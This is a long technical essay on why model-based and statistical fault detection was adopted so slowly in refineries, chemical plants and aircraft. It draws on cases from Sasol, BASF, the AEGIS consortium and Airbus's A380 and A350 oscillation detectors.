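A high rate of false alarms doesn't by itself explain why plants did without observers, because the 778 a day calculated earlier for 200 residuals is a small fraction of the alarms Shearwater's operators once received. Plants probably tolerated bad alarm limits because the limits are easy to fix. A technician can correct nine troublesome alarms without touching the others, but an error in a dynamic model can disturb many residuals at once, and only someone who understands the model can correct it. Operators who are already overloaded also have little reason to want another source of alarms.

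### A statistical monitor at Sasol

The best-documented statistical monitor covers a single column at Sasol's plant in Brunsbüttel, Germany. *Real-time application of multivariate statistical methods for early event detection* (Darkow, Dittmar and Timm) describes how a team from the company and two universities built it. The column removes organic by-products from a slurry whose solids can clog its trays. Each column used to block about twice a year, and clearing it could take hours. The pressure at the bottom stayed within its normal range until the blockage occurred, so a pressure limit gave no early warning.

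The team chose seven variables after talking to plant staff, and read the operating journals to find 75 days of normal running. This gave about 21,000 records at five-minute intervals. Principal component analysis reduced the seven variables to four components, which explained 98 per cent of the variance.

Hotelling's T² was no use for detecting blockages because the normal feed rate varied by a factor of three, which moved T² even when the trays were clean. The team instead relied on a statistic much like the squared prediction error. They excluded data from periods when operators had flushed the column, and added a few variables, including the temperature difference across the column and the valve opening divided by the flow through the valve. This last ratio rises when a clogged column resists the flow, much like a simple parity equation, so the statistical monitor includes some physical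 knowledge of the process.

The software's default alarm limits assumed normally distributed data and would have caused false alarms, so the team used records of three earlier blockages to set higher limits. They also delayed alarms until a statistic had been over its limit for some time, and suspended monitoring in conditions such as a shutdown, when the valve is almost closed.

The finished monitor would have warned of one past blockage 41 days ahead and raised an alarm 14 days ahead. It went into permanent operation in August 2013, and its alarms and recommended actions appear in the ordinary control system. In January 2014 it detected a developing blockage, which the operators "presumably" avoided by flushing the column.

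This counts as adoption in the strict sense, but there is little evidence of how well it performs. Darkow and colleagues report one detection in the first few months and no count of false alarms, and the 41 days come from a historical test. They are right to write "presumably", since nobody can know whether the column would have blocked without the flushing.

### Where statistical monitoring spread and where it stalled

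Some early reports of industrial use covered live monitoring, and others covered studies of old records. Kourti and colleagues list six published applications to continuous processes from 1991 to 1994: a ceramic melter, a polymerisation process, a refinery's catalytic cracking section, photographic paper, a pulp digester and a mineral-processing plant. They describe only the first two as monitoring. In the other four, engineers analysed how the plant had behaved or diagnosed past problems.

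Live systems remained uncommon long afterwards. Darkow and colleagues cite a 2002 statement by NAMUR, an association of automation users in the process industries, describing a "remarkable gap" between the available methods and its members' few applications. They also cite a 2008 paper that found few documented cases where operators, rather than specialists, interpreted the results in real time. They list five successful applications: a Saudi Aramco refinery's fuel-gas system, a steel caster, a pulp digester, an aluminium smelter and a hydrofluoric acid plant.

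Refineries seem to have been especially slow adopters. Laurier and Callahan, in *Practical Challenges and Opportunities in Applying Multivariate Methods in an Online Context*, find this surprising because refiners had enthusiastically adopted model-predictive control, which needs more computing. But computing is a small part of the effort. Sasol's project needed very little of it, yet people still had to read journals, conduct interviews, and clean the data and set thresholds by hand.

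*Industrial Implementation of on-Line Multivariate Quality Control* (2005), by Chiang and Colegrove of Dow Chemical, applied principal component analysis to product quality measurements and called single-variable charts the standard industrial practice. By 2012, when *Industrial Experiences of On-Line Fault Detection and Process Monitoring* appeared, multivariate methods had become more important in Dow's troubleshooting. *Real Time Plant Support with Focus on Enterprise Manufacturing Intelligence (EMI)* describes the company as still moving from alarm limits and single-variable charts towards multivariate monitoring.

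Some obstacles remained in 2020. In *Utilizing big data analytics in the chemical industry*, Castillo (2020) reports a reluctance to run plants with black-box models and says that maintaining models after they go live needs further work. Staff skills are another constraint. In *Maximizing returns from enterprise manufacturing intelligence and multivariate statistical process control*, Seasholtz, Crowley and colleagues (2021) discuss how to combine single-variable and multivariate charts so that people without data science training can use them.

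The chemical company Arkema had similar trouble. Amort writes in *Creating real value from real time process monitoring* that the time needed to develop, deploy and maintain multivariate models often limits the number of applications. Arkema built a central server to manage the models for all its plants. This makes sense for a company with dozens of monitors, but it is a lot of work for a plant that wants only one.

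Companies publish little about monitors they have switched off. *An industrial perspective on implementing on-line applications of multivariate statistics*, by Miletic, Quinn and colleagues, contains the most candid remark, that industrial applications have had "mixed results". They had built such systems themselves, and some remained valuable to the steelmaker Dofasco. The complaints about maintenance suggest that others may have fallen out of use because the plant changed, the model produced more false alarms, and the engineer who built it had moved on. Without a record of abandoned systems, nobody can tell how often this happened.

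A monitor can last when the plant's own staff maintain it. *Fault diagnosis methods and their applications in the process industry* describes a system at the Hitura nickel mine in Finland that identifies the type of incoming ore from measurements in the concentrator. The mine's personnel maintained it from 1996, and it was still in use when the review appeared in 2011. Operators had to change how they ran the process when the ore changed, so the system was useful in ordinary operation, even though a change of ore isn't a fault.

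### Controller performance monitoring

The detector with the largest documented deployment checks whether each control loop holds its variable as steadily as it could. A common way to measure this begins with the loop's delay. If a correction takes d samples to have any effect, no feedback controller can remove the variation caused by shocks in the last d samples. Software fits a simple model to routine records of the loop's control error y:

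y(t) = e(t) + ψ₁e(t−1) + ψ₂e(t−2) + …

Here e is a random shock, and each ψ is the fraction of a shock that remains after that many samples. Dividing the unavoidable variance by the actual variance gives the performance index:

η = (1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ²_(d−1)) / (1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + …)

Suppose the delay is two samples. If 90 per cent of each shock is left after every sample, the index is 1.81/5.26, or 0.34. If half is left, the index is 1.25/1.33, or 0.94, and retuning could gain very little. Software can calculate the index from ordinary records and the length of the delay, so nobody has to write equations for the process or disturb it with tests.

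BASF has monitoring of this general kind on more than 30,000 loops at Ludwigshafen in Germany and more than 10,000 at Antwerp, according to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Controller Performance Monitoring*. Saudi Aramco has it on about 15,000 PID loops and 50 model-predictive controllers. The loop counts are first-hand, since employees of both companies contributed to the account, but it belongs to a series of success stories and probably leaves out the disappointments.

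Building an observer for each of BASF's 40,000 loops would take about 180 person-years, even at one working day per loop. Controller performance monitoring avoids nearly all of this work.

Loop monitoring also has plenty of problems to find. The IEEE Control Systems Society cites studies in which only 40 per cent of industrial loops performed satisfactorily, while the rest could have poor tuning, a bad configuration or a faulty actuator. When problems are this common, even a mediocre test is useful. If a test flags 80 per cent of bad loops and 20 per cent of good ones, 86 per cent of its flags are correct when 60 per cent of loops are bad, but only 4 per cent are correct when 1 per cent are bad. An observer that watches for rare faults is in the second situation, so it has to be far more accurate to be trusted as much.

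The results go to engineers, who can look into a poorly performing control loop next week. A wrong flag wastes some of their time, but it doesn't distract an operator during an emergency.

### What became of AEGIS

The most ambitious attempt to put advanced diagnosis into refineries began with the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, which Honeywell formed in 1992 with large petrochemical companies, software firms and universities. In 1994 the consortium began a $16.6 million research programme, about half of it funded by the American government. The programme produced a prototype called AEGIS (Abnormal Event Guidance and Information System), which *Managing Abnormal Situations II* (Bullemer, Cochran and colleagues, 1997) describes in detail.

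AEGIS was meant to detect a problem, find its cause, propose goals, plan a response and help operators carry it out. For detection and diagnosis, it ran several methods side by side, including expert rules, maps of cause and effect, and numerical models. Each method wrote its results to a shared memory called a blackboard. Venkatasubramanian writes that the consortium adopted this framework from Purdue, where his group had tried it in a study of an Amoco catalytic cracking unit.

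Bullemer and colleagues saw a place for observers in the system because they thought that refineries could seldom afford triple sensors like those in aircraft, and that observers could supply some of the missing redundancy. But they also wrote that most chemical processes are unique, which makes accurate first-principles models hard to build, and that very few processes suit theoretical modelling.

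The first AEGIS prototype went through 22 scenarios on a simulated cracking unit. In each, a variable moved by up to 15 per cent of its range, over a minute in the fast scenarios and an hour in the slow ones. Bullemer and colleagues report that AEGIS consistently identified the problems and caught slow drifts, on average, before they reached 5 per cent of scale. They don't report how often it raised false alarms. By 1997 the second version covered two simulated units with more than 700 pieces of equipment and 4,500 possible malfunctions.

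The simulated units came from first-principles models that Honeywell used to train operators. A training simulator only has to behave like a plausible refinery unit, but a fault detector's model has to match the readings of a particular one. The prototype's success therefore did little to show that anyone could fit such a system to a real plant at reasonable cost. Tools for installing it easily were still listed as future work.

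Process Engineering's *Extension for abnormality research* (2000) reported that the members would pay for three more years of research. According to Honeywell, mathematical and statistical techniques showed promise of finding faults hours or even days before ordinary alarms. Engineers from Honeywell and ExxonMobil presented a paper in 2000 on deploying a platform for several diagnostic methods. In 2005, NOVA Chemicals reported results from a prototype for early event detection. Neither AEGIS nor its successors seem to have become a widely used diagnostic product.

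Other parts of the work did reach the market. In 2003 the consortium's director told Automation World that many of its software ideas were starting to appear in Honeywell's tools for operators and its alarm-management services.

ExxonMobil, one of the members, kept part of the diagnostic side. In its patent, Emigholz and colleagues combine principal component analysis with simple engineering checks. One check compares a measured flow with the flow expected from the valve's position, and another compares the material entering a unit with the material leaving it. With a flow meter on the inlet, the valve check would catch the stuck valve on the heated tank. The checks are in effect parity equations without dynamics, so an engineer can write one in minutes and show it to an operator as a plot with the normal area shaded.

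The statistical half of the system uses principal component analysis. The patent lists eight assumptions behind this method, such as a steady average and linear relations, and states that normal refinery data violate all of them to some degree. Even the simple checks need exceptions for open bypass valves, recalibrated instruments and redirected flows. One of the inventors, Sourabh Dash, is probably the researcher who had tried observers on a simulated reactor at Purdue. A patent doesn't prove that a system is in use, but ExxonMobil was interested enough to file a later version, *Application of abnormal event detection technology to delayed coking unit*.

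By 2017 the consortium's members had contributed about $40 million, 85 per cent of it for research. The consortium's advice was mostly about people. Downes recommends fewer alarms, clearer screens, current procedures, better communication and more training. Better displays at NOVA Chemicals improved the detection of events before an alarm by 38 per cent and shortened the time to solve problems by 41 per cent, saving $800,000 a year. Downes lists using AI to make early event detection "less costly to develop" as a future development, so development cost was still a problem more than 20 years after AEGIS began.

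### Why plants paid for predictive control

Model-predictive control needs a dynamic model too, and engineers usually get it from step tests. They raise or lower one input by a few per cent, hold it there, and record how each measured variable responds until it settles. They repeat the moves to average out noise. A unit with ten inputs and eight two-hour moves per input would need 160 hours, or nearly a week of round-the-clock testing. Software then fits a response curve to each pair of input and measured variable, so nobody has to derive the model from the chemistry.

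The controller uses these curves to run the unit closer to its most profitable limits. According to a major vendor's figures, quoted by Craig, Aldrich and colleagues in a 2011 review, advanced control raises throughput by 3 to 5 per cent and cuts fuel and electricity use by 3 to 5 per cent. The review also describes a steel reheating furnace in which better control cut gas use by 5 per cent. A typical plant of that kind makes 500,000 tonnes a year and uses about 65 cubic metres of gas per tonne, so it would save about 1.6 million cubic metres a year.

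The plant's meters record the gas and the throughput every day, so managers who doubt the benefit can switch the controller off for a week and compare. Published accounts seldom compare a project's cost with its savings, but suppose, for example, that a unit earns $50 million a year. Raising throughput by 3 per cent would be worth about $1.5 million a year, and a $1 million project would pay for itself in eight months. Vendors probably overstate their percentages, but the project would still pay for itself in two years if the true gain were a third as large.

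Better fault detection could recover only part of the 3 to 8 per cent of capacity that the consortium estimated plants lose to unexpected events. Automation World gives the consortium's breakdown of incidents as 42 per cent due to people and their working conditions, 36 per cent to equipment and 22 per cent to the process. If losses divide in the same way, plants lose between 1 and 3 per cent of capacity to equipment faults, and some of these faults happen too suddenly for early detection to help.

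The detector's benefit is also hard to measure, because it consists of accidents and shutdowns that don't happen. Shell's alarm clean-up at Shearwater paid for itself through one fewer shutdown a year, according to Downes. But the number of shutdowns varies from year to year anyway, so a manager would need several years of records to be sure of such an effect, whereas they could see a change in throughput within weeks.

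### The same residual in a controller and a detector

Defenders of the cost explanation can reply that control and fault detection need different models, because a controller tolerates errors that a detector cannot. Predictive controllers commonly correct their predictions by adding the latest residual (the measured output minus the predicted output) to all future predictions.

The one-state plant from the discussion of model error shows how well this works. Its output settles at the same value as its input, but the model predicts only 95 per cent of that. To reach an output of 100, the controller first sets the input to 105.3. The plant settles at 105.3, so the residual is 5.3. The controller adds 5.3 to its next prediction and lowers the input to 99.7. After two moves, the output is within 0.3 per cent of the target. An open-loop detector with the same model would have a permanent residual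 of about 5.

Unmeasured changes in the feed cause the same trouble. A controller corrects for them after a few samples, but they disturb a detector's residual even when the model is perfect. A related reason for the lack of observers in chemical plants, according to Venkatasubramanian, is that estimation for control and fault diagnosis have different objectives.

The reply is correct, although the Japanese engineers' complaints suggest that a controller can tolerate only so much model error. The reply implies that a week of step tests produces a model good enough for control but perhaps not for detecting small faults. The detector also needs a tight bound on the model's error, which requires further testing at each operating point.

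But even this higher modelling cost doesn't fully explain the limited adoption. A unit with a predictive controller already has a model and already calculates prediction errors. Those errors are too rough to reveal a small sensor bias, but they should reveal an actuator that has lost half its effect. Adding an alarm to them would cost very little. If modelling cost were the only obstacle, hundreds of units with predictive control should have gained coarse fault detectors, but there is little sign that they did.

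Statistical monitoring doesn't need a dynamic model, so its slow spread in refineries is also hard to explain by the cost of such models. A lack of products doesn't explain it either, since Sasol bought its software, and ABB offered one early-detection system based on principal component analysis and was developing another with Shell and Statoil.

In their review, Craig and colleagues report that the chemical industry makes extensive use of extended Kalman filters, which are observers for nonlinear models, to monitor and control batch processes, especially polymerisation. These observers can estimate quantities that instruments can't measure in time, so operators benefit from them in every batch, even when nothing breaks. Craig and colleagues don't say whether the observers also raise fault alarms. This use does show that chemical companies will build and maintain nonlinear dynamic models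 when the output is useful every day.

Cost and visible benefit together explain this pattern better than modelling cost alone. Controller performance monitoring is cheap and finds common problems. Predictive control is expensive, but its savings can be metered. An observer for rare faults is also expensive, and its benefit is uncertain and slow to appear. Statistical monitoring costs less than an observer, but its benefit is just as hard to prove, and its adoption has been patchy.

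Early publicity may also have mattered. Craig and colleagues write that a few successful, well-publicised installations can be enough to make advanced control an industry standard, as happened in cement. Observers for fault detection never had a well-publicised success in refining. The records cover too few technologies to separate the effect of this lack of publicity from that of a poor return on investment, and each would have made the other worse.

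### Recent refinery projects

Alarm management is still a problem. The figure of two million alarms a month at Rompetrol comes from a recent project, more than 30 years after Milford Haven. Emerson's software tracks alarm rates and recurring sequences at the Rompetrol refinery so that engineers can correct the alarm limits, but the refinery still relies on limit checking.

Newer detectors learn from plant data. At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, Honeywell's HALO system predicted pressure disturbances and cycle delays 12 minutes ahead, according to Automation World's *Use of Predictive AI in the Oil & Gas Industry Offers Lessons*. That is enough time for an operator to act. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* reports that the company tested it on only one spalling, a procedure that removes coke from furnace tubes. The prediction was accurate,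 but one test isn't enough to establish a rate of missed or false alarms.

The same project gave operators a tool that searches past alarms and shows which responses worked. Total had earlier decided to roll out software with a similar purpose across its refining and chemical plants, after a pilot in Antwerp that began in 2017. PI Process Instrumentation's *Improving operations with advanced analytics* describes how the software helps engineers check whether an event has happened before and what conditions caused it. Such a tool is useful for every unexplained event, even when no detector raised an alarm first.

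## Case reports from aircraft and car engines

Aircraft suit model-based detection better than refineries do. Engineers know the physics of a hydraulic actuator well, the controls move often, and an undetected fault can be catastrophic. Yet airliners still detect most faults by comparing duplicate parts. Airbus has used at least two model-based detectors in airline service, on the A380 and the A350, and both detect the same kind of fault. Carmakers use simple engine models more widely, largely because emissions law requires them to monitor their engines.

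### Duplicate hardware and voting

A typical airliner has three inertial units, which sense its motion, and three air data units, which work out its speed and altitude from air pressure. The flight computers compare the readings within each group and reject any that disagrees with the others. *The Challenge of Advanced Model-Based FDIR Techniques for Aerospace Systems* (Zolghadri, 2013) calls this the standard industrial practice (FDIR stands for fault detection, identification and recovery). Zolghadri, a control theorist at the University of Bordeaux who has developed detectors with Airbus, writes that the basic trade-offs have changed little since the 1960s, although software has largely replaced analogue circuits.

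If three airspeed sensors read 250, 251 and 290 knots, the computer uses the middle value, 251, and rejects the third sensor if its reading stays too far from the others for long enough. When the aircraft accelerates, all the healthy readings rise together, so the differences between them stay small. By contrast, the residual of a slightly wrong model grows with the input even when nothing has failed. Engineers don't need a model of the aircraft to compare sensors, but they still have to allow for noise, signal delays and flight conditions when they set the thresholds.

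The duplicates also take over when a part fails. An observer can detect that an actuator has stopped working, but it can't move the rudder, so the aircraft still needs the second actuator. Zolghadri thinks models can supplement the duplicates in aircraft but not replace them. Many early papers on model-based detection began by arguing that models should replace hardware redundancy because it is heavy and expensive, much as Beard had called idle standby parts wasteful. Zolghadri considers this argument potentially very misleading for aircraft.

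Voting fails when most of the sensors are wrong in the same way. Travé-Massuyès, Jauberthie and Alcalay, of Airbus and the French laboratory LAAS, warn that redundant air data sensors are vulnerable to a common fault, especially one that affects them in the same way at the same time. If each of three sensors fails independently once in 100,000 hours, two of them will fail in the same hour about three times in ten billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause, such as ice, that also disables a second sensor, double failures become about a hundred times more frequent.

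A model can help when two of three airspeed readings go wrong together and a vote would select a wrong speed. In *From theory to flight tests* (2014), Goupil, Dayre and Brot of Airbus show this with recorded flight data. They estimate two further speeds from other information and weight each sensor by how well it agrees with those estimates. After a brief disturbance, the computer settles on the one correct sensor.

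### The runaway check

A new fault detector has to compete with existing checks, such as the standard one for control-surface runaway. A runaway is an uncontrolled movement of a surface such as an elevator, which can continue until the surface reaches its stop. The usual causes are failed electronics, a mechanical breakage or a malfunctioning flight computer. Each Airbus flight control computer has a command channel, which drives the actuator, and a monitoring channel, which compares the surface's actual position with a computed one. If the gap exceeds a threshold for a set time, the system switches off the actuator or removes the computer from control.

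Zolghadri (2017), in *Turning model-based FDIR theory into practice for aerospace and flight-critical systems*, writes the comparison in terms of the electric current that drives the actuator's valve:

r = i_COM − K(u_MON − y_MON)

Here i_COM is the current the command channel sends. The monitoring channel independently computes the commanded position u_MON and measures the surface's position y_MON, usually with a separate sensor on the surface. K is the gain that converts a position error into a current.

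Suppose K is 1 milliamp per degree, the command is 0°, and the command channel's position sensor starts to read 3° too low. The command channel sends 3 milliamps to correct an error that doesn't exist, while the monitoring channel calculates that the current should be zero, so the residual is 3 milliamps. As the surface moves to 3°, the command channel reduces its current to zero and the monitoring channel's calculated current falls to −3 milliamps, so the residual stays at 3 milliamps. Feedback control hid the biased sensor in the heated tank, but it can't here because the monitoring channel has its own sensor.

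The set time prevents brief disturbances from causing alarms, but the surface keeps moving during that time. At 40 degrees a second, it moves another 4 degrees in a tenth of a second. The airframe has to be strong enough for the resulting load, so a faster detector could allow a lighter structure.

The check calculates a residual, but it needs only a gain, a subtraction and a second sensor. It has no dynamic model that could go out of date. Zolghadri says it covers the faults sufficiently and causes no false alarms, though he gives no count of flight hours to support this.

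### Four thousand papers, few aircraft

Zolghadri's first paper describes the situation in 2011. A Web of Science search had found around 4,000 papers on fault detection and diagnosis published in the previous decade, across all fields of engineering. Yet to the best of his knowledge, in-service aircraft and spacecraft made extremely limited use of modern methods. His only airliner example is the A380's detector for "a very specific failure case". He based his conclusions on his experience in European research projects, not on a survey of aircraft, but he worked closely with Airbus and would probably have known of any other detectors there.

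He places the problem on the technology readiness scale, which NASA developed and companies use to judge how close an invention is to routine use.

| Level | Stage | Who usually does the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic principles, laboratory work and case studies | Universities |
| 4–5 | Validation in a relevant environment, such as a test bench with real flight computers | Few people |
| 6 | Demonstration of a prototype | Industry |
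| 7–9 | System tests, certification and proven use in flight | Industry |

Zolghadri calls levels 4 and 5 a "dead valley". University researchers usually lack the test benches, and companies have little reason to spend money on a method that has worked only in simulation. In his 2017 paper, he adds that universities reward publications, whereas work at these levels is slow, risky and often confidential.

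He also argues that the existing checks leave little room for a new method to improve on them. A new runaway detector would have to improve performance or resistance to false alarms without worsening the other. This can't explain limited adoption in general, because refineries had alarm systems that overwhelmed their operators and they didn't adopt observers either.

Certification makes a change more expensive. Goupil and colleagues explain that flight control software falls under Design Assurance Level A, the strictest category, which requires someone other than the code's author to verify it. The probability that a fault occurs and goes undetected must be below one in a billion per flight hour. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, the detector must miss fewer than one in 10,000 of those faults. False alarms must also be rarer than flight computer failures, or the detector would make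 the aircraft less reliable in service.

### The ADDSAFE benchmark

The largest attempt to move designs from research into industrial use was ADDSAFE (Advanced Fault Diagnosis for Sustainable Flight Guidance and Control), which ran from July 2009 to October 2012 with European Union funding. The Spanish company Deimos Space led the project, and the other members were Airbus, the universities of Delft, Leicester and Hull, and research groups in Germany, Hungary and Bordeaux. The main account is the *Final Report Summary* published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. It is the project's own report, so its statement that the goals were "amply satisfied" is not an independent assessment.

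Airbus supplied a simulation of a generic twin-engine airliner with its control laws, actuators, sensors, pilot inputs and wind. It also set the faults:

| Part of the aircraft | Faults to detect | Benefit of detecting smaller faults or detecting them sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Flight sensors | One or two of the redundant sensors for angle of attack, vertical load or yaw rate | Less drag from wrongly positioned surfaces |
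| Left inboard aileron | Stuck at a small angle, disconnected, or misplaced by a biased sensor | Less fuel burned in cruise |
| Aileron and elevator actuators | Unwanted oscillation, runaway, or an elevator stuck at zero | Smaller loads, so a lighter structure |

Existing monitors on commercial aircraft already detected all these kinds of fault well enough for safety. Airbus wanted to detect smaller faults, or detect them sooner, to save weight and fuel, which is not the motive in most academic papers. The detector therefore has to be justified by the better aircraft design it allows. A manufacturer can calculate the weight saved much more easily than a refinery can count the shutdowns it avoided.

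The competing designs used most of the field's methods. Hull and Leicester entered observers. Delft entered an adaptive Kalman filter and a method that identified the aircraft's aerodynamics in flight. The Hungarian institute SZTAKI entered parity relations and geometric filters in the tradition of Beard's thesis. The German Aerospace Center's runaway detector began as a signal-based method, and its designers later added a model to make it more robust.

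Deimos used a filter that minimises the worst-case error in estimating the fault. In *Model-Based FDIR*, the filter's developers, Marcos, Peñín and Caramagno, trace the approach to a 2005 simulation of a Boeing 747, which they rate at readiness level 2. The approach took about seven more years to reach level 5 or 6.

### From simulation to the test bench

Deimos tested the designs in a campaign of 2,200 simulated runs. In 1,200 of them the aircraft was healthy and flew six kinds of manoeuvre, and in the other 1,000 it had a fault. All but one of the designs had no false alarms. One missed 0.3 per cent of the faults, which the project considered acceptable, and four exceeded the permitted detection time. In all, nine of the 14 designs met every target. (Marcos and colleagues count 13 designs.)

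These are good results, but they can't show that a design meets the certification limits. With no false alarms in 1,200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as one in 400, at 95 per cent confidence. Even if each run had simulated an hour of flight, an aircraft that flies 4,000 hours a year could have ten false alarms a year. Detecting all 1,000 faults shows only that the miss rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, 30 times the limit of one in 10,000 in the certification example.

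Deimos also estimated how much of the flight computer's capacity each design would use:

| Share of the computer's capacity | Number of designs | The project's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 14–22% | 3 | Unrealistic |
| 3–7% | 5 | Acceptable on the newest computers |
| 0.3–2% | 5 | Excellent |

Seven monitors at 14 per cent each would use almost all of the computer's capacity, and an airliner has many surfaces and sensors to monitor. Some teams used models that adjust continuously to speed and altitude, but the project found that simpler linear designs could also meet the targets, because each scenario concerned only a small part of the aircraft.

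Airbus had planned to take two designs to its test facilities but took five. Its engineers programmed them into real flight control computers and tested them on an actuator test bench and in a flight simulator with a real cockpit. The manoeuvres included take-offs with a failed engine or a crosswind. In the first tests, the designs lacked robustness (the project's term for resistance to false alarms), although at least four of the five had raised no false alarms in earlier simulations. Some also missed faults in particular configurations. The teams corrected these problems over several rounds of testing.

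Some of the trouble came from how Airbus writes flight software. Its engineers build a program from a small set of approved graphical blocks, such as adders, filters and look-up tables, and a tool turns the diagram into code. Goupil and colleagues show that multiplying by a five-by-four matrix, which takes one block in ordinary simulation software, takes a page of separate multiplications and additions in Airbus's system. The computer also stores numbers with limited precision. In ADDSAFE, rounding the coefficients of a filter above second order could make its output diverge, so designers had to split such filters into a chain of simpler ones.

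A round of testing could occupy up to 20 engineers. The project had budgeted for two rounds, but Airbus added a third and paid for a fourth itself. These extra rounds are better evidence of Airbus's interest than the praise in the final report. But the project did not include flight tests, and Airbus still considered the methods "quite complex".

The five designs reached technology readiness level 5 or 6 in the final demonstration. As far as is publicly known, none seems to have entered airline service since. *Actuator fault detection in aircraft systems* describes Bordeaux's ADDSAFE design for detecting oscillating control surfaces, which kept the decision rules already in use on the A380. The oscillation detector that later flew on the A350 used a different filter.

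### Complaints from both sides

The project ended with a workshop at Airbus in Toulouse, where 55 people from companies, universities, research agencies and the European aviation regulator discussed why aircraft makers had adopted so little model-based fault detection. Andrés Marcos of Deimos and Philippe Goupil of Airbus organised it. *Report on EU/IEEE-CSS Workshop* (Marcos, 2013) is Marcos's own summary of the complaints on each side, not a poll of those present.

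The companies complained that academics didn't respect how much the companies' models were worth. A good aircraft model takes years and a large investment to develop, so a manufacturer will release only a simplified version, for an agreed purpose. The academics replied that they couldn't show the limits of a method without enough detail about the aircraft and the model's known flaws. Marcos thinks both complaints were reasonable, because companies are often overprotective, while academics treat modelling as a minor contribution and expect the company to fix any problem with the model, even one that their own method causes.

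The industrial view of certification was "No certification, no flight!!!" Airworthiness rules are only part of the difficulty, because experienced engineers also rely on unwritten judgement. The academics didn't want to become certification experts, so they asked companies to select the few most important requirements and express them as clear measures, instead of handing over all the regulations.

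The third dispute was about tuning. Companies wanted a step-by-step design procedure with settings that correspond to physical quantities, so that their own engineers could adjust a detector for another surface or another aircraft. The ADDSAFE designs had between six and more than 40 settings, many with no clear physical meaning. Trying only three values for each of six settings would mean testing 729 combinations, and testing every combination of 40 settings would be impossible.

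The tuning complaint suggests that adoption depends on more than a model's accuracy. Airbus had about as good a model as a detector designer could hope for, yet it hesitated over methods its own staff couldn't easily adjust. Zolghadri (2017) similarly writes that a rudimentary method engineers have mastered may work much better than a complex one they can't tune.

### Oscillating surfaces on the A380

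The A380's detector is designed to detect an oscillatory failure, in which a false signal in the control loop makes a control surface swing back and forth. The oscillation puts extra loads on the structure and can interact with the way the wings or tail flex. Airbus has to design the structure to withstand any oscillation too small to detect, so a more sensitive detector allows a lighter aircraft.

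*Oscillatory failure detection in Flight Control System of civil aircraft* describes a detector that uses a nonlinear model of a hydraulic actuator. The detector estimates where a healthy actuator would have moved the control surface and subtracts this from the measured position. In models of this kind, the actuator rod's speed depends on the hydraulic pressure and the forces pushing against the surface. The paper's model covers only one component, so it is much simpler than a model of a whole aircraft or a chemical plant.

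The computer then counts the oscillations in the residual. If the residual swings between +1° and −1° twice a second, and the computer raises an alarm after three full swings beyond a threshold of 0.5°, the alarm comes after about a second and a half. If the model is wrong by a steady 0.7°, the residual stays above the threshold but never crosses to the other side, so the count doesn't rise.

This helps explain why such a simple model is good enough. The detector looks for oscillations, which a constant model error does not produce, so it avoids the one-state plant's problem of telling a steady fault from a steady mismatch. Model errors that change with the pilot's commands could still look like an oscillation when the pilot moves the controls back and forth, so the detector needs a reasonably accurate model as well as a counter.

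The detector met a specific need, and Airbus doesn't appear to have removed any duplicate sensors or computers because of it. When the detector finds a fault, the aircraft can switch to a healthy actuator next to the faulty one. The detector therefore relies on the hardware redundancy that earlier theorists hoped to replace.

Its developers report complete coverage of oscillatory failures on the A380 and no false alarms. Xue and Yao (2019), in *Oscillatory Failure Detection for Flight Control System Using Voting and Comparing Monitors*, argue that methods based on analytical redundancy, such as this one, can't cover every source of oscillation, and they propose voting and comparison instead. Both claims may be true, since the sources of oscillation depend on how a manufacturer has built its control system.

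### The A350 detector

For the A350, Airbus wanted to detect smaller oscillations. Airbus and the University of Bordeaux kept the A380's actuator model and decision rule. The A380 version ran the model without correction from the measured position, but the A350 version uses a form of extended Kalman filter, which corrects its estimate of the actuator's position at every sample and re-estimates the parts of the model that vary in flight.

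An ordinary extended Kalman filter calculates the derivatives of the model's equations at each step. The version on the A350 instead evaluates the model at nearby points and uses the differences, which reduces the computing load. The researchers also derived a systematic procedure for tuning the filter, which addressed one of the complaints from the Toulouse workshop.

Better estimates make the residual smaller when there is no fault, so the threshold can be lower. Goupil and colleagues report that the smallest detectable oscillation is half what it was, with false alarms still within operational requirements. If the structure responds in proportion, the load from the largest undetected oscillation also halves. The published accounts don't give the weight saved.

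*Signal and model-based fault detection for aircraft systems* reports that a model-based method from the Airbus–Bordeaux projects was certified on the A350, which made its first commercial flight on 15 January 2015. The abstract doesn't identify the method. Goupil and colleagues had already written that the A350 used the new filter for oscillatory failures. Goupil also co-authored *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* (Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2023), which confirms that nonlinear filtering for this fault is certified and in use on the aircraft.

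The A350 detector is therefore a clear case of adoption in the strict sense, because it runs on airline flights and the flight control system acts on its alarms. It also shows that Airbus prefers to innovate in small steps. Goupil and colleagues advise academics to start with small improvements to the method already in service and try something more radical only afterwards. The A350 team replaced one part of a certified detector that engineers already understood.

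### Two detectors that stopped at testing

In two other Airbus–Bordeaux projects, a reliable check was already in service. The first project aimed to detect a jammed control surface. The researchers kept the existing residual and threshold test but put a small Kalman filter between them, with two settings to tune. This halved the threshold, and so halved the smallest angle at which the computer could detect a jam.

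Airbus tested the jam detector for false alarms on 15 A380 flights totalling 70 hours, without introducing a real jam. Even 70 hours without a false alarm would only rule out rates above about one every 23 hours, so the flights were more useful for finding unexpected behaviour than for measuring reliability.

The second project, which Zolghadri (2017) describes, would supplement the runaway check. The computer continually fits a simple equation to the surface's position y and the command u:

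y(k) = a·y(k−1) + b·u(k−d)

The delay d is the number of samples before a command has an effect. On a healthy actuator, b is clearly different from zero because the surface responds to commands. During a runaway, the surface stops responding, so its last position becomes the best predictor of its next one. The estimate of a then moves towards 1 and the estimate of b towards 0, and a statistical test on b triggers the alarm.

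Zolghadri's detector uses parameter estimation, which needs inputs that keep changing, but Goupil and colleagues point out that a long-range aircraft can cruise for hours while its control surfaces hardly move. The detector therefore checks whether the data vary enough and can stop updating its estimates when they don't.

On the Airbus actuator bench, the detector caused no false alarms. Zolghadri compares its detection time with the existing check's for four kinds of fault, at high and low runaway speeds, on the ground and in simulated cruise. The detector was faster in 11 of the 16 cases, equally fast in four and slower in one. It used about 0.1 per cent of the computer's capacity, roughly 4.5 times as much as the existing check.

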